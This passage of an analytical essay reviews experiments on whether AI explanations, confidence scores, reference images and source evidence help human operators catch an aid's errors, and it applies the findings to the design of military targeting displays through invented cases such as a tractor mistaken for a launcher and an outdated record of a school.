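In a hard maze, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without the route drawn in would accept about 15% of them with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the route made no difference in easy mazes, but their interval is too wide to support this because it is also consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. The results for medium mazes suggest a benefit but don't establish one.

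The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the drawn route, but participants had to trace them through the maze step by step. Participants given written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those given no explanation. This counts against the rival account, which predicts that a long, official-looking reason increases acceptance. It also supports the effort account, because only the form of the explanation had changed.

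In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, and each judged about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could be several per cent. In the last study, people gave up part of their pay to have the route drawn in, and gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The sums were only a few cents, but the choices fit the idea that people notice when an explanation saves them work.

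The bonus matters for targeting because armed forces decide what to reward. If superiors count approvals per shift, operators in a strike cell have a reason to accept the aid's recommendations. Superiors can give them a reason to check instead by reviewing a sample of approvals and asking about the mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues built their mazes so that every error appeared in the explanation as a crossed wall. They note that real systems do not supply such ideal explanations, so the result may not carry over to targeting aids. The researchers had also pre-registered two earlier studies in which people answered questions from Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted. They stopped both early because the expected effects did not appear to be large, and did not report the figures. They think even the longer passages were too easy to skim, which may be so, but the clearest success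 for their theory still comes from the second kind of task they tried.

### Errors that leave no trace

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the review experiments, argue, more strictly, that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this well, because following it takes seconds while finding the exit takes a long search. A sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia does the same for an answer to where Einstein was born.

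In the paper's film review example, an AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights a passage that praises the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but further down the reviewer calls the film terrible. Someone who checks the highlight finds that it is accurate but still doesn't know whether the verdict is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, teams shown only the AI's answer and confidence score also did better than either member alone. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, and the mazes are one of the five successes. They also counted overall performance,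 not the correct rejection rate.

They give two reasons why explanations seldom expose errors. First, an AI often makes a bad decision for a credible reason, as with the film review. Second, it may reach the right answer for a bad reason. A person who spots the bad reason may then reject the correct answer, and a careful person can avoid this only by solving the problem from scratch, which saves no time.

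Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. People often reach a conclusion by instinct and justify it afterward, and a listener can still check the justification. This is a fair point when the answer is right, but it seems too quick when the answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier has reacted to the shadow of some trees, and a separate language model writes "raised tube visible" to justify the label. If the picture is poor, the operator may look for a tube and find something like one. A faithful highlight on the shadow would have revealed the mistake. An invented reason can still fail a check, but it is less likely to reveal the error that the aid actually made.

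### Laborious decisions and doubtful ones

The maze results suggest that explanations help most with hard tasks, but a study from Munich found the reverse. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 participants to read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. All of them saw an AI's answer, and 97 also saw the words that had counted most for and against it.

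The researchers picked 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong and on which most volunteers in a preliminary test had disagreed with it. They measured difficulty by how far people without AI agreed with one another:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. The difficulty is 0.2 if 84% choose the same profession and about 0.63 if only half do. The score measures doubt, so a biography counts as easy if nearly everyone gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

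On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words as an explanation agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the answers. Agreement rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster in the group with explanations and was slightly higher in that group on the hardest biographies. The evidence for this crossover is moderate. It was statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy, and the two groups' increases relative to people who had no AI did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty.

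A more worrying finding for designers is that people who saw the AI's wrong answer chose it more often than people who judged the biography without AI. This was true at every level of difficulty, with or without an explanation. On easy cases, the highlighted words reduced these errors, but not to the rate of people working without AI.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because "hard" means different things in them. A large maze takes a lot of work, but its answer is certain once someone has traced the route. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two or three professions still seem plausible at the end. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction and suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

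Targeting involves both laborious tasks and uncertain ones. Finding one launcher among 300 vehicles in a wide image is laborious, but once the aid has marked the vehicle, a trained analyst may see at a glance whether the label is right. Whether a blurred shape under a camouflage net is a launcher is uncertain, and highlighting part of the image doesn't make it sharper. Operators probably want an explanation most in the uncertain cases, but the Munich results suggest that this is where explanations help least in spotting errors.

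The operator's own traits also seem to matter. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), a short conference paper, reports that in a geography-guessing game the benefit of an explanation depended on the combination of its form and user traits such as openness and experience. If people need experience to recognise a bad reason, an explanation that helps a veteran analyst may mislead a new one.

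### Right advice with a wrong reason

Operators check the aid partly against their own knowledge of launchers, and a bad explanation could damage that knowledge. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of correct advice paired with an incorrect explanation.

In the study, 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Each person judged six photographs alone, twelve with whatever help their group was given, and six more alone. One group had no help. The others saw correct classifications from GPT-4o, a large language model, with no explanation, a correct explanation, or an explanation that did not fit the style GPT-4o had named.

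| Help during the main task | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% |
| Classification only | 88% | 65% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 93% | 73% |
| Classification and wrong explanation | 86% | 63% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the result a misinformation effect and describe its impact as lasting, but their figures support a weaker claim. The later test came minutes after the main task, in the same session. People who had seen wrong explanations scored about nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). The people who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as those who had seen no explanation, and better than those who had had no help.

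Wrong explanations seem to have harmed participants' understanding more than their scores. Participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Those who had seen wrong explanations averaged 55%, compared with 62% for those who had seen only the classification, and the difference remained significant after correction. Some had apparently learned to name the styles but picked up false ideas about what defines them.

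In targeting, this kind of damage would be hard to notice. Suppose an aid correctly labels launchers for weeks but keeps highlighting the camouflage netting around them. Operators approve the nominations, later reports confirm the targets, and the operators may come to treat netting as the sign of a launcher. When the aid then nominates a lorry under a net and highlights the netting, they have less independent knowledge with which to catch the error. The experiment was too short to show this happening, and its participants started with almost no knowledge of architecture, so trained analysts may be harder to mislead.

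### Gains and losses that cancel out

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others pooled more than 300 measured effects from experiments that combined people with AI. Big Medium's summary, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, reports that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well the combinations performed, and that people who were less accurate than the AI were also poor at telling when to trust it.

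Explanations may do nothing, or they may prevent some errors and cause about as many others. An example with assumed figures shows how the second could happen. Suppose the aid makes 100 wrong nominations, and an operator looking only at the image rejects 60 and accepts 40. If half of all errors show up in the reason the aid gives, the explanation could expose 20 of those 40. If the operator examines the reason in 10 of those 20 cases, and has usable evidence to compare it with in eight, the operator catches eight more errors.

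With only the label, the operator would have rejected 60 of the wrong nominations. For 30 of these, the reason shows nothing amiss, and a plausible reason may lead the operator to drop a justified doubt. If that happens one time in five, the operator accepts six of them. Overall, the correct rejection rate rises from 60% to 62%, a change that few trials could detect.

If only a quarter of errors show in the explanation, the same steps give four errors caught and nine let through, and the rate falls to 55%. The rate falls because the explanation exposes fewer errors and makes more of them look correct, not because the operator is less attentive. An average effect near zero is therefore a poor guide to any particular aid, because the effect depends heavily on how that aid's mistakes arise.

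### A tractor with a pipe

An aid identifies a vehicle on a farm track as a missile launcher. The vehicle is actually a tractor towing a long irrigation pipe on a trailer, and the display highlights the pipe.

This is about as favourable a case as an operator will meet. The aid has mistaken the pipe for a launch tube, and the highlight lies on the pipe, so the error shows in the explanation. The operator can see in the image that the pipe is too thin and overhangs the trailer, that nothing on the trailer could raise it, and that the vehicle in front has the large rear wheels of a tractor. Checking takes a few seconds, less than studying every part of the vehicle, because the highlight already marks the feature on which the nomination is based.

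But the highlight can also make a wrong label more convincing. It shows where the aid looked but not what it took the object for, so an operator who has just read "missile launcher" may see a tube there because the label led them to expect one. Fok and Weld describe this as confirmation bias. Its strength probably depends on how clear the image is. In a sharp image the operator can recognise a pipe, as people given the easy biographies mostly recognised the profession, but in a hazy one a long bright object on a trailer looks just as a launcher would, and the highlight becomes a reason to strike.

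Recognising the pipe also doesn't prove the aid wrong, because the pipe could be lying in front of a real launcher. The operator still has to judge the vehicle by everything else that is visible.

### A site record that is out of date

Outdated intelligence about the site reportedly contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. That report does not establish that an AI system nominated the school, or that anyone who approved the strike saw a reason generated by software. An old record can also mislead human planners who use neither. The case that follows is therefore invented, though it has the same kind of fault.

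Suppose an aid draws on a database that lists a building as part of a barracks. The army moved out some years ago, and the building is now a school. The aid nominates it as a target and explains, "Listed as military accommodation; inside the perimeter of a known base." On a second line, it adds that the coordinates match the target file.

The operator may read the whole explanation and find nothing wrong, because it accurately describes why the aid made the nomination, and the aid's conclusion was reasonable given its data. The error is in the record, and the explanation repeats it. In the tractor example, the operator could also see what the aid misread, but here the operator sees only the information the aid was given.

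Opening the sources may not help either. If planners filled in the target file from the same database, the two match because they repeat one old claim. An operator who takes the match as confirmation will become more confident without learning anything new. A clear recent photograph would be independent evidence if it showed something a barracks would not have, such as a marked playground or children arriving in the morning. An image taken at night or during the holidays might look the same whether the building was a school or a barracks.

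The record's date is the only sign of the error that the display could show. An operator who sees that an entry was last checked eight years ago ought to question it. But in the convoy experiment, showing the age of a report without saying how to use it undid much of the benefit of giving a reason. Age is also hard to interpret for buildings, because their use does not change on a fixed schedule, and a barracks may stay a barracks for fifty years. The operator needs to know when someone last confirmed how the building was used, which is different from when someone last edited the entry. The database may not include the date of that confirmation.

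To check the nomination properly, somebody has to obtain a new image, ask a person who knows the town, or search public maps and local websites for the name of a school. That takes as much work as investigating the building without the aid, so the explanation saves no effort. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, an operator in this position will usually accept the nomination, especially if the aid's earlier nominations at the base were correct. Better wording of the explanation would not change that, but a rule requiring someone to confirm the building's current use before a strike might, because they would have to look for the evidence that the explanation lacks.

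## Choosing what the display should show

Operators can catch a mistake from a display only if the display shows some sign of it. In the school example, the display showed almost no sign that the record was out of date, so neither a heat map nor a better text explanation would have helped. Designers with room for one or two additions beside the label therefore need to know which mistakes each addition can reveal and whether people notice them. Researchers have compared displays mostly on civilian tasks, such as reading X-rays, naming dog breeds and checking news claims. Their results are more useful for ranking displays than for predicting how many wrong nominations an imagery analyst would reject.

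### Highlighted regions and cue boxes

The simplest highlight is a box around the object. A heat map, which colours the most influential parts of the image, can show that the aid responded to the shadow of some trees. It helps much less when the aid relied on the right part of the image but misidentified the object, as with the pipe on the tractor's trailer.

Heat maps are often coarse as well. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used Grad-CAM, a common method, on a network that reduces each picture to a seven-by-seven grid. Grad-CAM calculates one value per cell, and software then smooths the 49 values across the picture. In a close view of a lorry, such a map can highlight the rear half but can't distinguish a tube from the frame beneath it. Researchers also disagree about how faithfully heat maps reflect what the network did.

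Kayser's team recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and asked them to check an AI's findings on chest X-rays. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 with each of four displays: the finding alone (for example "pneumonia"), or with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three experienced radiologists had rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was medically correct.

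Over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the AI was wrong, people with heat maps were right about six percentage points more often than people with text. But heat maps misled people when a wrong finding came with a map that the radiologists rated highly, perhaps because it marked an area that really was abnormal, or when a right finding came with a poor map. In those cases accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. A designer can't hide just the misleading maps without knowing which findings are wrong.

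Heat maps also did poorly in experiments with ordinary photographs. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) tested them on 320 lay people and 11 experts. Overall, the maps were no more useful than similar pictures from the training set. On dog breeds, which look much alike, people who used heat maps to check the AI's labels did worse than the AI alone. Telling a launcher from a long lorry is probably more like telling dog breeds apart than like recognising everyday objects.

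A cue box also affects how people search the rest of the picture. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, had people search simulated terrain for military targets, some of which were marked by a cue. The cue helped people find the marked targets but drew their attention away from unmarked ones. An analyst who studies one boxed vehicle may miss a second launcher at the edge of the frame. A better explanation inside the box would not fix this, and might make it worse by holding the analyst's attention there longer.

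### Reference images

For comparison, the software shows the operator a few reference images beside the new one. These are the training pictures most similar to it by the network's measure. If every launcher in the reference images has a cradle under the tube and the nominated vehicle doesn't, even an operator who has never learned about cradles could notice the difference and have a reason to reject the nomination.

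In *Visual Correspondence-Based Explanations Improve AI Robustness and Human-AI Team Accuracy*, Taesiri and two colleagues (2022) improved on plain reference pictures by also marking the patches that match the new photograph, such as a bird's beak in both pictures. People saw the AI's label and decided whether it was right. They rejected wrong labels more accurately with matched patches than with any other explanation the team tested.

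The choice of pictures also matters, because a set drawn only from the class the aid has nominated is one-sided. A long vehicle shown beside five launchers will look somewhat like a launcher. *PCNN*, a later study by Giang Nguyen and others, added pictures from the other classes that the AI rated as likely. Lay people who saw this wider set relied less on wrong labels and made more accurate decisions than those who saw only pictures of the AI's first choice. The equivalent for a targeting aid would be to show launchers next to timber lorries, mobile cranes and tractors with trailers.

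Trained analysts would probably gain less than these participants because they already know what many of the vehicles look like. The usefulness of reference images also depends on the collection they come from. If it contains no irrigation trailers, the display can't show one as an alternative, and the closest pictures may all be launchers. A good decoy defeats the comparison because its makers built it to look like a launcher.

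### Written reasons

A written reason such as "eight-wheeled chassis with a raised tube" gives an operator two features to check against the image, while "configuration consistent with a launcher" gives none. Most experiments on written reasons don't separate these two kinds, and their results are discouraging.

In the X-ray study, participants did worst on wrong advice when they had only a written explanation, answering correctly 7.3 percentage points less often than with text and a heat map together. When the AI was wrong but radiologists had rated the text fairly highly, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did about six points better with text than with the other explanations, because they agreed with the AI anyway. These results suggest that text mainly made people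 more willing to agree with the AI.

This may be partly because the software could not generate an explanation of why its finding might be wrong. The network first chose a finding, and a language component then wrote an explanation for it in the style of real radiology reports. Nearly 78% of participants still ranked text alone first or second among the four displays, compared with about 23% for heat maps alone. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although all four displays used the same network.

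Text and a heat map together are the most promising display in this study, but only when good explanations accompany right findings and poor ones accompany wrong findings. Under that condition, people shown both were more accurate than people shown neither, by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures). They also beat people shown text alone by 7.1 points and people shown heat maps alone by 4.5. When the quality of the explanations did not match the correctness of the findings, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The likely benefit for targeting is that an operator can compare the two and notice an error, for example when the text mentions a raised tube but the heat map is warmest over the trees. But the study does not show that participants made such comparisons, and decisions with both explanations took 43 seconds on average, compared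 with 36 for the finding alone.

### Fluent reasons from language models

Plain wording does not seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. GPT-4o also made predictions, which were right about seven times in ten. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

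The reasons did not change accuracy significantly, but people followed the prediction more often when they had one. Neutral reasons increased this most clearly. Extreme reasons had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In a later exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. An armed force would therefore not remove the risk by telling its software to write soberly. The participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which should have made bad advice easier to notice than it would be in a strike cell.

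In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals submitted to a health competition, making 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's pass-or-fail recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made people more likely to follow the recommendation, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

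The harm came from rejections. According to the technology journalist Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version of the paper reports that the rationales led evaluators to follow wrong advice to reject proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced, "substantially increasing false negatives". Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, adds that the rationales also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through, and that evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time with or without them. The rationales therefore changed which mistakes people made, even though the average agreement rate stayed about the same.

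The two versions of the paper differ on whether AI help with rationales is better than no help. The 2025 abstract reports that people with either kind of AI help outperformed people working alone. In the newer version, as Wright quotes it, only the bare recommendation improved decisions. The benefit of rationales over no help is therefore less settled than the finding that rationales added nothing to a bare recommendation.

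An aid that only nominates targets makes no error exactly like these wrong rejections, but some software also checks a proposed strike for reasons to stop. When it displays "no protected site lies within the blast radius", it rules out a danger much as the model ruled out a proposal. A neat explanation of that finding could discourage the operator from checking a map, and a missed site would do far more harm than a wrongly rejected grant application. No experiment has yet tested whether explanations have this effect on strike checks.

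Some people used the rationales well. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reports mouse-tracking data on how closely people examined the recommendations. When the model advised failing a proposal on objective criteria, people who examined the advice more closely overrode it more often, especially if they had the rationale. They may have looked longer because they already doubted the advice, so the data don't establish that closer reading caused the overrides. On subjective criteria, people followed the model 12 points more often with a rationale than without. A targeting rationale is probably safer when it sticks to things an operator can count or measure, such as wheels, than when it gives an impression of the site.

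Studies of medical diagnosis suggest the same. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions for money. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects were the same for any AI, explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, since 0.52 × 4.3 roughly equals 0.48 × 4.6. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would add nearly four points. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy from such a trial would recommend the explanations, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

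Subject knowledge may reduce the effect. DHInsights describes a study in which a language model's explanations did not make doctors more accurate but gave them a better sense of when their own answers were right. An analyst who knows which decisions are doubtful can at least send those for a second look.

### Chat or dashboard

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch more errors when they can question an aid than when they read a fixed explanation. The 57 participants had experience with AI but were not necessarily drone operators. Each audited 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drone networks, six of which were wrong. A control group saw only the verdict. A second group had a dashboard that showed which measurements had driven the alert, how the verdict would change if they were different,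 and similar analyses. A third could ask questions in a chat, where a language model ran the same analyses and answered in prose.

The rows showing how many right and wrong alerts each group accepted are rough estimates from the published agreement and accuracy figures, assuming every decision was a yes or no. The other rows come directly from the paper.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
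| Right alerts accepted (estimate) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong alerts accepted (estimate) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Right first judgments kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both explanations helped people accept correct alerts, but neither appears to have helped them reject wrong ones. RSR fell much more steeply than the estimates would suggest, but it covers only the wrong alerts that participants had first judged correctly, and the groups may have differed in their initial judgments. The chat and the dashboard drew on the same analyses, so the gap between them would have to come from presentation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers were easier to accept without looking at the raw data.

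The gap in RSR between the chat and dashboard groups is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Each group had only 19 people, and results varied widely within groups. The fall from the verdict-only group to the chat group is much less likely to be due to chance. Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90).

### Confidence scores and reliability statements

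Unlike a confidence score, a reliability statement describes the aid in general, for example that it is right 80% of the time.

Researchers have studied reliability statements with combat identification aids, which send a signal to a soldier or vehicle and report "friend" if a transponder replies. Otherwise they report "unknown", which covers enemies but also friends with broken equipment. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, told some participants how reliable the aid was and left others to work it out. Those who were told better matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, compared ways of showing reliability in the identification display itself.

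In signal detection terms, a reliability statement can improve response bias. A shooter should want stronger visual evidence before firing if "unknown" means an enemy two times out of three than if it means an enemy nine times out of ten. But like the sentence about testing in the aircraft experiments, a reliability statement can't show which "unknown" is a friend.

A calibrated score that varies between nominations can do more, because it is evidence about the particular vehicle. An operator can combine it with what they see:

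odds that the nomination is right = (score ÷ (1 − score)) × strength of the operator's own evidence

A score of 0.87 gives odds of about 6.7 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. Suppose the operator sees what look like logs, and that this is ten times as likely if the vehicle is a lorry as if it is a launcher. The odds fall tenfold to 0.67 to 1, so the chance of a launcher is about 40%. With a score of 0.60, the chance would be only 13%. The calculation assumes that the logs haven't already lowered the network's score. If they have, the operator would count them twice and reject some real launchers.

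Few operators will do this arithmetic, but pilots in one study used a changing confidence score sensibly. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that detected ice on a simulated aircraft. All of them knew its overall reliability, and half also saw its continually updated confidence. Those who saw the confidence had fewer icing-related stalls and more often reversed a mistaken response. Their advantage may have depended on low-confidence advice being usually wrong, which it was not in the unmanned-vehicle test, where labels made no overall difference.

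A bare number has also helped people catch more errors than a written explanation, though not conclusively. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and others in which people caught 37.5% of a language model's errors when they saw its estimated probability of being right, and 16.2% when they saw its written explanation. In an August revision of their paper, the researchers reported that the differences between their four kinds of support were not significant (p = 0.055), changed the title and concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective". The experiments are worth repeating with more people before anyone designs a display around the result.

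People also follow uninformative certainty scores. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made an AI's stated certainty unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used its verdict more often when certainty was above 50% (63% of the time) than when it was below (47%). They had little way of knowing this, and operators would have the same problem if their aid lost its calibration in unfamiliar terrain, because the score would look just as precise. Armed forces that display scores therefore need to recheck them against confirmed outcomes whenever the aid moves to a new area.

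### The sources themselves

Source evidence lets the operator check whether a nomination is well supported. It can show that the nomination rests on one intercept, that the sources conflict, or that the newest photograph is three years old. It is the only addition discussed here that can reveal facts the aid misread or did not use, provided the operator opens the sources.

Warren's team tested whether people do. Their 208 participants judged eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim they saw an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two text documents they could open with a click. One group saw no further explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain. Participants could use the verdict or choose "do more research", much as an operator can hold a nomination. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

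| | No written reasons | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People relied on the documents more than on anything else, and only three of the 208 never opened one. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, between 10% and 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues think more people opened documents in their study partly because the documents were on the same screen. A targeting display should probably put the image or the intercept one click away, not in a separate system.

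Participants read less when they were given written reasons, apparently because some treated the reasons as a summary and stopped there. This did no measurable harm. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right or wrong verdicts, and all three had a d′ of about 1. The group that received explanations of uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, which looks like a small shift towards caution.

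We can't tell from the study how much the documents helped, because every group had them. The study also didn't test evidence without a verdict, because the AI always gave one. Some researchers propose leaving the verdict out and listing the evidence for and against each possibility. The operator would see the points for "launcher" and for "lorry" and would have to choose. This might prevent the AI's verdict from shaping what the operator sees, but it would be slower, and the software could still write one of the lists badly.

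The documents were limited in a way that matters for intelligence work, because the researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to consider the sources reasonably reliable. Participants tried to work out the origins anyway, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An operator could likewise trust a report because it gives exact coordinates and times, even though these may be wrong. A source list therefore needs to give each item's origin and date and indicate whether two items come from the same original report.

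### Matching displays to errors

The best choice depends on how the aid fails. Before buying a display, an armed force could collect a few hundred of the aid's confirmed mistakes and sort them by cause. If most come from confusing targets with look-alikes, reference pictures that include those look-alikes have the best supporting evidence. If most come from old records, heat maps would be a waste of money. A calibrated confidence score is cheap to add and can help direct operators' attention. The case for showing only written reasons is the weakest, even though people tend to prefer them.

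The table below covers four causes of error. "Data" means that in at least one experiment, people used that display to judge wrong answers of a similar kind, and "inference" means that the entry follows only from how the display works. All the data come from civilian tasks, so even the "data" entries need a trial with real nominations.

| Cause of the error | Highlighted region | Reference images | Written reason | Confidence score | Source evidence |
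|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike object, such as a timber lorry | Unreliable, since the highlight may fall on the right object (data) | Yes, especially with pictures of the look-alike (data) | Poor alone, sometimes better with a heat map (data) | Sometimes, if calibrated (data, mixed) | Perhaps, if another sensor recorded the object (inference) |
| Decoy built to resemble a launcher | No (inference) | Only if the collection includes decoys (inference) | No (inference) | Probably not, since a good decoy earns a high score (inference) | Best chance, through heat, radar or movement records (inference) |
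| Stale record, such as a barracks that is now a school | No (inference) | No (inference) | Only if it states when someone last confirmed the use (inference) | No, unless the score takes age into account (inference) | Yes, if a source is recent and independent (inference) |
| Unfamiliar terrain | Yes, if the aid reacted to the background (inference) | Perhaps, if even the closest pictures match badly (inference) | Unlikely (inference) | Only if someone has recalibrated it there (inference) | Perhaps, if the source comes from outside the imagery (inference) |

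## What explanations do when time is short

An operator with a long queue can't read every reason, study every image and open every source. An explanation can save time by shortening the check or by replacing it. Highlighting the long object on a vehicle's back shortens the check if it helps the operator see at once that the object is a stack of logs. The explanation replaces the check if the operator reads "eight-wheeled chassis with a raised tube" and approves without looking at the vehicle again.

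Decisions get faster whether the explanation shortens the operator's check or replaces it, so decision time alone can't show which happened. Operators should still reject at least as many wrong nominations as before if the explanation shortens the check, but fewer if it replaces the check, especially when the explanation shows no sign of the error.

By this test, the results of the unmanned-vehicle experiments at the University of Western Australia are mixed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of them. When the aid gave fuller reasoning, participants made correct decisions faster and accepted correct advice more often, but the rate at which they rejected wrong advice didn't reliably change, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. So they saved time but didn't use it to catch more errors. The pooled times cover only correct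 decisions, so they don't show how quickly people accepted wrong advice.

### Twelve seconds instead of 25

One of the laboratory's experiments, reported in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the aid's choice of vehicle. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. Showing more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy and raised trust and usability ratings, but it didn't reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

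This is disappointing, because the fuller display does some of the comparing for operators, which should help most when they don't have time to do it themselves. Tatasciore and Loft think time pressure affects how people process the extra information. The 12-second deadline was tight. In the same laboratory's 2024 study, students had up to 25 seconds and took 11 or 12 seconds on average to make a correct decision. A 12-second limit would therefore cut short many of the slower decisions, probably including those where people check most carefully.

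Practice also matters. In the second experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, the fuller display made no difference to their speed or to how well they told right advice from wrong, but by the last block it improved both. A strike cell that receives a new display mid-campaign may therefore benefit little from it at first.

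Tatasciore and colleagues mainly tested whether people make better use of the reasoning if they choose when to see it. Participants could open it instantly with a click, and did so on 41% of missions. About a fifth of participants never opened it. In the first experiment, people opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but hardly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants had up to 24 or 30 seconds and no queue of urgent cases waiting, so operators in a hurry might well open the reasoning even less often.

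### Paying to check

Researchers can see most directly whether an explanation replaces checking when checking is a separate action they can count. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) let participants in the vehicle task verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but charged them money for each use. They also varied the stakes of each decision and gave one group fuller reasoning than the other.

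People who saw the fuller reasoning did less checking with the calculator, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a heavier workload. They also took longer to decide, unless they saw the fuller reasoning.

Loft and colleagues count the drop in verification as a benefit because it came with faster decisions. That is fair for the vehicle task, since using the calculator is a waste if the display already contains what it would have shown. But the two are not equivalent when the aid has made a mistake, because the calculator works from the original figures, while the explanation presents the aid's own working, with the same omissions. In the school example, a phone call to someone who knows the town could expose the outdated record, but a line on the display confirming that the coordinates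 match the target file could not. An operator who skips the call because the line looks thorough saves time but decides on weaker evidence.

The fuller display seems to have removed the extra time operators spent on high-stakes decisions, which is also a concern. Slowing down is sensible when a mistake would be serious, and commanders would want an operator to do so before a strike near a school.

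The effect of stakes is less certain than this study suggests. The 73 participants in the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* also stood to lose more of their bonus on high-risk missions, but they didn't reject more wrong advice on those missions. They don't seem to have had a calculator, so raising the stakes may help mainly when people have an obvious way to act on their concern. If so, a "high collateral risk" banner would do little unless operators also had a quick way to look for evidence.

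Another option is to show only the supporting information, without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared displays with and without a recommendation. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely without one. But in this task, extra supporting information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation, and recommendations made them faster and more accurate overall.

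### Puzzles against the clock

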